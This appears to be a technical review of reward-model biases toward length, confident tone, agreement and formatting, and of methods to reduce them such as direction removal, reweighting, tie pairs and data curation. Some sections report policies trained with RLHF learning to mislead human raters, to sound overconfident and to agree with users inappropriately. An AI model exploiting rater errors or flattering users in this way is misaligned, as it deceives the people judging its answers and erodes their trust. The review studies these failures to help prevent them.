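DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, performed at chance on concise solutions. It appeared accurate on padded ones only because it gave longer solutions higher rewards. The four newer models lost accuracy when the correct solution was padded. Their developers had chosen training data to discourage verbosity and seem to have overcorrected. The rise in reward with length that the same paper found on a general benchmark may therefore reflect useful detail rather than padding.

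The models that were less biased towards length weren't less biased towards confidence. The newer models lost two to three times as much accuracy as DeBERTa when the correct answer was hedged, partly because DeBERTa had little accuracy to lose. But on maths questions, the newer models also preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one at least 94% of the time, compared with 73% for DeBERTa.

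*One Bias After Another* then tried to remove each bias from the finished models without retraining them. For hedging, the method averages the final hidden state over hedged responses, subtracts the average over direct ones and scales the difference to length one. This gives a direction p. The method then removes whatever part of each hidden state h lies along that direction:

h_new = h − (p · h) p.

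After this change, hedging a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by at most 1.8 points, and in two of the five it raised it slightly. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The same method narrowed the gap between concise and padded maths solutions. It also reduced position bias, where a model's accuracy depends on where the correct option appears in a list, but only partly and not in every model.

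Removing the direction for agreement did not work for sycophancy. The paper used only questions that the reward model could answer without help, so an ideal model would never follow a wrong suggestion. The removal made the models less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but it also made them less likely to accept right ones or had other drawbacks. This makes sense if agreement and correctness often occur together in the training data, as they do when users make valid claims.

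DeBERTa's 63.3% overstates its sycophancy, because it also rejected the correct answer about 40% of the time when the user suggested it. Adding any suggestion seems to have confused the model. AllenAI-Llama-8B followed correct suggestions 99.6% of the time and wrong ones 58.3% of the time, which is much clearer evidence that it defers to users.

The paper also describes a bias towards the writing style of particular language models as too complex for this method. It measured how much more likely a response was under one language model than under a group of others, and correlated this with reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models.

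The difference between simple and complex biases is indirectly relevant to the order of learning. Im and Li measured distinguishability by the difference between averages, and the direction p is that difference scaled to length one. If hedged and direct answers were already well separated in the base model, we would expect a reward model to learn to penalise hedging early. But *One Bias After Another* computed p only after training, so it doesn't show whether the answers were well separated beforehand.

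### What happens when a policy trains on these scores

A policy can exploit errors that raters miss. When Hosking and colleagues added the assertive instruction, crowd workers recorded a lower error rate, while the researchers themselves recorded a higher one. The increase is within the margin of error, but a developer who had only the crowd workers' judgements would have seen an improvement.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues reported that human approval of a trained policy's answers rose without a matching gain in correctness. This result is about what the policy learned to produce, so it could occur even if the reward model had learned every feature at the same speed.

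There is also some evidence that this training makes models sound more confident. Zhou and colleagues compared three GPT-3 models: a base model, one with supervised fine-tuning and one that also had reinforcement learning from human feedback. The first two used more phrases expressing uncertainty than certainty, while the third did the opposite. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning, sounded more assertive than other models whose responses received similar quality ratings. In both studies, the models may also have differed in other ways.

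A later, more controlled experiment did not find this effect. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model for 600 steps with Skywork-Llama-8B, the last reward model in the table above, using four random seeds. Although this reward model strongly penalises hedging, the policy's stated confidence and its accuracy on trivia questions did not change. Confidence rose and trivia accuracy fell only when the researchers added a length penalty, which apparently shifted the training pressure from length to confidence.

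One possible explanation is that the policy rarely hedged even before reinforcement learning. It started from a version of Llama already tuned for chat, and such models seldom hedge. Zhou and colleagues found phrases expressing any degree of certainty in only 5% of answers when they didn't ask for them. Reinforcement learning would then have had few hedged responses to discourage. A policy that started from a base model might have changed more.

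Policies can also become sycophantic without any human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as empathy and social harmony into grading criteria, then trained another small Llama model on the scores. After 1,000 steps, policies trained on criteria that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than policies trained on criteria that suppressed them. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to cause this problem, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The result shows that an automated judge can introduce the bias, but not how often this happens in practice.

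### Why a bias shared by raters would last

None of these studies scored a reward model at several points during its training, so they show which cues raters respond to and which ones finished models rely on, but not which cues the models learned first. The GPT-3 comparison follows a sequence of training methods, not the order in which a single model learned features.

A reward model can prefer confident responses because raters do, even if it doesn't learn confidence before correctness. Suppose raters notice the mistake in a confident wrong answer 9% of the time and in a cautious wrong answer 57% of the time, as the table from Hosking and colleagues suggests. Suppose also that they choose the other response when they notice the mistake, and otherwise choose the more confident response 60% of the time, an invented figure for a mild preference.

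In a conflict pair, where the wrong answer is the confident one, raters then choose the correct response with probability

0.09 + 0.91 × 0.4 = 0.454.

If the correct answer is the confident one, raters choose it with probability 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.6 = 0.828. Raters with this mild preference would choose the correct response in most conflict pairs only if they noticed more than one in six confident mistakes.

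Now train the two-weight reward model on these labels, with the two kinds of pair equally common and the signals for confidence and correctness equally large. Its margin m on a conflict pair, counted as positive when the correct response scores higher, follows

dm/dt = 0.454 − σ(m).

The margin starts at zero, falls steadily to −0.18 and stays there. The model learns correctness from the first step, and correctness eventually adds 0.69 to the margin, but confidence subtracts 0.88. Throughout training, the effect of confidence is about 1.3 times as large as that of correctness. The model therefore ranks every conflict pair wrongly, even though it never has a phase when it has learned tone but not correctness.

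More training or more pairs from the same raters won't help, because the model is already approaching the best fit to its labels. In the earlier two-cue example, by contrast, the model learned the surface cue faster because that cue was larger, and the difference disappeared as training went on.

Researchers could look for either pattern with the four kinds of answer from the hedging test. Confidence agrees with correctness when a direct correct answer is paired with a hedged wrong one. Two direct answers, one correct and one wrong, are a matched pair, and a hedged correct answer with a direct wrong one is a conflict pair. Testing one reward model trained on raters' labels and another trained on verified labels for the same responses would distinguish between the two explanations. An early dip in the second model's accuracy on conflict pairs would suggest that confidence is easier to learn,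 since all of that model's training labels would be correct.

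## Attempts to make reward models rely less on style

Each way of making a reward model rely less on style also tests an explanation of why it relied on style. If the model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones but style outweighs correctness in its scores, weakening the style cue should be enough for it to rank many of the conflict pairs correctly. If it can't distinguish them, weakening the cue will at best raise its accuracy on conflict pairs to chance, or 50%. And if gradient starvation kept the model from learning correctness, retraining it with a weaker style cue should also raise its accuracy on pairs matched for style.

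### How RM-Bench separates style from correctness

Testing these predictions requires pairs of responses in which style and correctness vary separately. RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, each with correct and incorrect responses. Its developers checked maths and code responses against known answers and unit tests. For chat, they inserted factual errors into good answers by GPT-4o. The safety prompts include harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and requests it should answer because they only sound harmful, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

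The original responses are detailed and use Markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. A language model rewrote each one in two plainer styles, one detailed but unformatted and one short. Pairing every version of the correct response with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons, which are divided into three splits.

| | Incorrect, short | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, detailed and formatted |
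|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct, detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In Easy pairs, style agrees with correctness; in Normal pairs, both answers have matched styles; and in Hard pairs, style conflicts with correctness. A model that ignored style would score about the same on all three. The quality of the match depends on the rewriting, since a shortened answer may have lost a detail that made the original right or wrong.

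### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang and colleagues started with a biased reward model they had built from Gemma 2 9B and 74,508 pairs in Skywork, a public collection. They kept the same pairs but changed how much each one counted in training.

To find the new weights, they produced many slightly different versions of the trained model by continuing its training with added noise. Across these versions, they measured how the loss on each training pair varied with the loss on each RM-Bench split:

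susceptibility = −Cov(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss).

Suppose the versions that fit a particular pair unusually well also do unusually well on the Hard split. The covariance is then positive and the susceptibility negative, so giving this pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. Wang and colleagues used the susceptibilities of all the pairs to calculate the smallest set of changes to the pairs' weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the other two. About 5% of the new weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected responses. They then trained a new model with these weights.

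The next table gives accuracy before and after reweighting, averaged over five runs.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Maths | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Harmful requests | 99.1% → 92.8% | 98.6% → 99.4% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Requests that only sound harmful | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |
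| Overall | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |

The drop in accuracy on Easy pairs was intended, because the old model had gotten some of those pairs right by relying on style. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank from 45 to 17 percentage points.

These gains may be overstated because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench to calculate the weights, choose the strength of the change and measure its success. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, accuracy fell slightly, from 77.4% to 76.0%, but they had also consulted that benchmark when choosing their settings.

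The weights reflected more than response length. When Wang and colleagues set the weights by length alone, at a similar overall strength, Hard accuracy rose to 72.0% but Easy accuracy dropped to 46.3%. The model now favored short, unformatted responses instead of long, formatted ones, and it lost 9.4 points on RewardBench 2. They ran this comparison only once and didn't tune it, so a gentler correction for length might do better.

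### Masked in chat, missing in code

A rough calculation helps separate the effects of style and content. If the margins in each split are normally distributed with the same spread, an accuracy of 84% means the average margin is one standard deviation above zero. As in the decisive test, half the sum of the Easy and Hard average margins estimates the effect of content, and half their difference estimates the effect of style.

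| | Content, before | Content, after | Style, before | Style, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Maths | 0.21 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Code | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Requests that only sound harmful | 1.23 | 0.64 | 0.56 | −0.59 |

In chat, reweighting removed nearly all the influence of style without changing the influence of content. The old model already picked the correct response in 73.2% of matched pairs, so it had some ability to recognise factual errors, which its preference for style had masked. After losing that preference, the model reached 65.9% on Hard pairs, whereas a model that couldn't recognise factual errors would have reached only 50%.

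In code, the model seems unable to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It was right on only 52.2% of matched pairs, where style gives no advantage to the wrong answer, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The Hard score adds little to this evidence because reweighting did not reduce the model's reliance on style in code. If it had, Hard accuracy would probably have risen only to about 50%.

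Wang and colleagues don't draw this distinction, and "missing" may be too strong. The underlying language model could represent whether a program works even if the reward model doesn't use that information, just as the reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested didn't fully use its ability to recognise truthful responses. A classifier trained on the hidden states to separate working programs from broken ones would help settle this.

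A second set of weights targeted each split in each subject separately and put the most emphasis on code, but it raised Hard accuracy in code by only 2.1 points, about one standard error. Reweighting can only amplify evidence already in the training pairs, and the Skywork pairs may contain little that separates style from correctness in code.

The results give little support to gradient starvation as the main cause. Overall accuracy on matched pairs fell by 1.5 points with the first set of weights and rose by 0.6 points with the second, so weakening the style cue didn't generally make the model learn more about content. Chat was an exception with the second set, where its accuracy on matched pairs rose from 73.2% to 77.7%.

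SteerRM, a 2026 method by Sun and colleagues, comes closer to a pure test of masking because it involves no retraining. It uses a separate network to break the reward model's hidden state into many features, then suppresses the ones linked to Markdown formatting while the model scores a response. The linear corrections in *One Bias After Another* work similarly. Wang and colleagues report that SteerRM's best main result was for a reward model called Tulu-3-8B-RM, which gained 10.3 points on Hard pairs, lost 5.5 on Easy pairs and barely changed on matched ones. The model can't have learned anything about correctness from SteerRM, so the gain on Hard pairs must have come from removing the influence of formatting.

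### When length was the right cue

The reweighted model did much worse on requests that only sound harmful. The correct response is to answer them, and answers are usually longer than refusals, so a preference for long responses had been helping.

Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the chosen response answered the request and was more than twice as long as the rejected refusal. These pairs had received an average weight of 0.27, and 27% of them had had their labels swapped. When the researchers set the weights of these pairs back to 1 and retrained, Easy accuracy on such requests recovered from 52.2% to 83.0%, while overall Hard accuracy stayed at about 57%. A small group of pairs can therefore have a large effect on one kind of request, and the problem would not have been visible in an overall score.

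The same weights also raised Hard accuracy in other sizes of Gemma 2, by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 in the 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. The training data must account for much of the bias within the Gemma family. The small gain in Llama suggests that the base model matters too, although Llama's training settings also differed.

### Why more data doesn't remove a surface cue

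Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) asked in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* whether a model would stop relying on surface cues with unlimited preference data. They analysed DPO in a simple case where the implicit reward is a weighted sum of features, so training is a logistic regression like the one in the two-cue example.

Let μ_s and μ_c be the average chosen-minus-rejected differences in the surface cue and in content. Let S_cc be the average squared difference in content, and S_cs the average product of the two differences. If margins stay small, the formula from Moya and colleagues for one feature of each kind reduces to

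final surface weight ∝ S_cc × μ_s − S_cs × μ_c.

The first term, called mean bias, is positive when chosen responses have more of the cue on average. The second, correlation leakage, appears when the cue and content vary together. It can give the cue a weight even when chosen and rejected responses have equal amounts of it on average. For instance, if longer responses tend to be better but chosen and rejected responses have the same average length, the best-fitting model penalises length slightly.

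Neither term depends on the number of pairs, so more pairs from the same source only make the estimate of the surface weight more precise. The weight causes errors only when the cue's relation to quality changes, as it can when a policy learns to pad its answers.

The two terms can also cancel, when μ_s = (S_cs / S_cc) × μ_c. This means that chosen responses have more of the cue only because they have better content, so a model that measures content accurately gives the cue no weight. The cue keeps its weight only if it helps to predict the raters' choices after the model has taken content into account, either because raters like the cue or because the model measures content poorly. The second reason would fit the results for code, where a model that can't detect whether a program works may have little except presentation to base its score on.

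### Adding ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in style. Each tie gets a random label, so the longer response counts as chosen half the time. Any preference for length then makes the model wrong on half of the ties, and confidently wrong if the preference is strong. Ties don't penalise a preference for better content, because the two responses have the same content.

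If content is ignored, a surface cue that agrees with the label in 60 of 100 ordinary pairs has an optimal contribution to the margin of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Including one tie per ordinary pair adds 50 agreements and 50 disagreements, so the cue agrees in 110 of 200 pairs, or 55%, and its optimal contribution falls to log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. With four ties per ordinary pair, it would fall to 0.08. Including the 75% content feature changes these results only a little. With one tie per pair, the surface cue contributes 0.17 and content contributes 1.09, which is almost exactly what content contributed without ties.

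Ties do less to change the order of learning. On average, a tie has no effect on a model that scores the two responses equally, and a model with both weights at zero scores all responses equally. The surface cue therefore gains the same lead over content in the first step. When the two-cue example is solved numerically with one tie per pair, the margin on conflict pairs falls about half as far below zero as before but takes nearly as many steps to recover.

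*Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up, uses this property to choose which ties to train on. A tie's effect on the weights is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the margin the model already gives it. For the same difference in style, a tie with a margin of 3 has almost four times the effect of a tie with a margin of 0.5. The method therefore trains a model on the ordinary pairs first, then picks the ties on which that model has the strongest preference. Under some simplifying assumptions, this is the best possible choice from the margins alone, and the paper reports that it needs fewer ties than random selection for a similar effect.

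The main test of ties on a language model used invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as lobby size and number of employees were only correlated with quality in the training data. The table gives the accuracy Moya and colleagues found when that correlation held, disappeared or reversed.

| | Same relation | No relation | Reversed relation |
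|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| DPO with ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Ties made the model much more robust without lowering its ordinary accuracy. However, the model did better when the relation between the misleading details and quality was reversed than when it disappeared. A model that still relied a little on those details should do the opposite, so the ties may have slightly overcorrected, or the two test sets may differ in difficulty.

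Ties are harder to build from real responses than in the hotel example, where no rater is needed to decide whether the lobby matters. A shortened answer makes a good tie with the original only if it keeps everything useful. If it loses information, the model learns from the random labels that the information is worthless. Moya and colleagues show that approximate ties can still work, but they haven't tested the method on natural preference data.

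### Borrowing responses from other prompts

An earlier method doesn't require writing new responses. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made new pairs for a prompt using responses to other prompts. If only one response in a pair belonged to the prompt, it counted as chosen. If neither did, the pair counted as a tie. Singhal and colleagues had used similar mismatched pairs to weaken length bias.

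The augmentation was meant to weaken every cue that a model can use without looking at the prompt, including cues nobody has thought of. In the augmented data, a long response was chosen when it answered the prompt and rejected when it didn't, so length no longer predicted the label well. About 60% of chosen responses were the longer ones in the original data, while the augmented data was closer to balanced.

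Most of the new pairs were so easy that the model would learn little from them. So Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model and kept only the new pairs where its prediction was off by at least 0.2. Adding these pairs increased the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. They then trained a second model, again from Gemma 2 9B, and compared the two on RewardBench.

| | Ordinary pairs | With borrowed responses |
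|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

Scores improved most on the difficult chat questions but fell on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because surface cues matter less in maths and coding. Another likely reason is that the new pairs train the model to prefer relevant answers. An incorrect solution to the right problem is labelled as better than a correct solution to a different problem, so most of these pairs don't train the model to find mistakes.

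After DPO training on labels from the second model, the policy's responses averaged 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. Its win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5% in a comparison that corrects for length, but only from 41.1% to 43.3% without the correction. Liu and colleagues also tested an artificial cue by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. In best-of-N sampling, the model trained with borrowed responses was less likely to favour responses containing the phrase.

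The ties in this method seem to have contributed little. Without them, the corrected win rate was 51.7% instead of 52.5%, and the score on another benchmark was slightly higher. This suggests that ties between two irrelevant responses add little once a developer has the other borrowed pairs. The result doesn't contradict Moya and colleagues, because those other pairs had already balanced many surface cues, and the comparison measured the quality of policies rather than the reward model's use of style.

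### Large-scale curation

The most successful approach on RM-Bench is also the least controlled experiment. The developers of Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models, collected 40 million preference pairs and used people and language models to select 26 million of them. Wang and colleagues reproduce the figures below from the developers' paper.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
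| V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40 million pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

An older model from the same developers, also based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 74.2% on Normal pairs and 49.3% on Hard ones. Unlike reweighting or SteerRM, the V2 models do better on conflict pairs and are also much more accurate on matched ones. They must have become better at recognising correct responses, as well as relying less on style.

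A larger base model also seems to help more when the data is good. With the older Skywork pairs, going from Gemma 2 2B to 27B raised Hard accuracy only from 41.5% to 44.3%. In the V2 series, going from Qwen3 0.6B to 8B raised it from 54.8% to 70.1%. The base models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. It's also hard to tell which part of the curation helped, because Wang and colleagues describe the smaller V2 models' training data in two incompatible ways.

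A high score on RM-Bench doesn't show that a reward model ignores cues that RM-Bench holds constant. For example, the V2 model based on Llama 3.1 8B is the Skywork-Llama-8B that strongly penalised hedging in *One Bias After Another*.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues used this reward model in the experiment where a length penalty made a policy more confident and less accurate, an effect they call reward bias substitution. The penalty took 4 or 8 points off the reward for every 100 tokens. It shortened the responses as intended, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked.

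A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a policy's responses vary in length and confidence, both in standard deviations, and longer responses tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5. The reward gives 1 point per unit of length and 0.5 per unit of confidence. If both features follow a normal distribution and the drift penalty has a strength of 1, the best policy changes average confidence by

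0.5 + (−0.5 × 1) = 0.

The reward for confidence has no visible effect because the reward for length offsets it. Removing the reward for length leaves a change of 0.5, so the policy becomes more confident even though the reward for confidence is unchanged. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in the experiment. A penalty on tokens may also increase confidence more directly, because it discourages qualifications and reasoning steps, which take up tokens.

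Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful repair from one that strengthens another bias or removes too much, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The test set doesn't contain the responses that a policy will move towards when trained on the new reward. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out these failures. Reweighting also lacks this evidence so far, because Wang and colleagues tested their reward models only on benchmarks and trained no policies with them.

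### What follows for building reward models

None of these studies tested whether training length affects how much a reward model relies on style. Liu and colleagues found that one epoch worked best, but they chose it for overall performance, so any advice on training length is an inference. If accuracy on conflict pairs is still rising at the end of the run, more new pairs should help. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models memorise exceptions, so new pairs are safer than repeated passes. If accuracy has levelled off below 50%, the two-cue calculations suggest that more pairs from the same source won't change much, and the developer should check the labels or add ties.

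Choosing a checkpoint by its agreement with held-out preferences can favour the more biased model, even if every label is correct. If style agrees with correctness in 60% of validation pairs and conflicts with it in 40%, the RM-Bench results imply that the original Gemma model would score about 69.5% and the reweighted one about 66.8%. If both kinds of pair were equally common, the two models would score almost the same. Nobody has tested this way of choosing checkpoints on a real reward model.

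Choosing by Hard accuracy alone would be a mistake too. Of the models that Wang and colleagues trained with the first target, the one with weights based only on length had the best Hard score, because it had learned to prefer plain responses. A sensible rule would be to choose a checkpoint with high accuracy on matched pairs and a small gap between Easy and Hard accuracy, whichever is higher. The pairs used to choose it should differ from those in the final evaluation, since picking the best of many checkpoints inflates the score on the pairs used to pick it.

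Before trying to reduce a reward model's reliance on style, a developer can use matched pairs to check whether the model can recognise correct answers when style is held constant. This procedure also follows from the results but has not been tested. The chat scores suggest that suppressing style is worthwhile when accuracy on matched pairs is well above 50%. When it is near 50%, as in code, the model first needs training on pairs with verified answers, or the developer can use unit tests instead of the model's judgement. Checking first matters because repairs can require a lot of computation. Calculating the susceptibilities for Gemma 2 9B took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

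The average barely moved when the reweighted model began to fail on harmless requests, which is direct evidence for auditing each kind of prompt separately. There is also direct evidence for testing policies, though only from a few experiments. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking a repair with at least two different starting policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. Best-of-N sampling is enough for a first check and requires no further training, because the developer can compare the responses that the old and new reward models pick.
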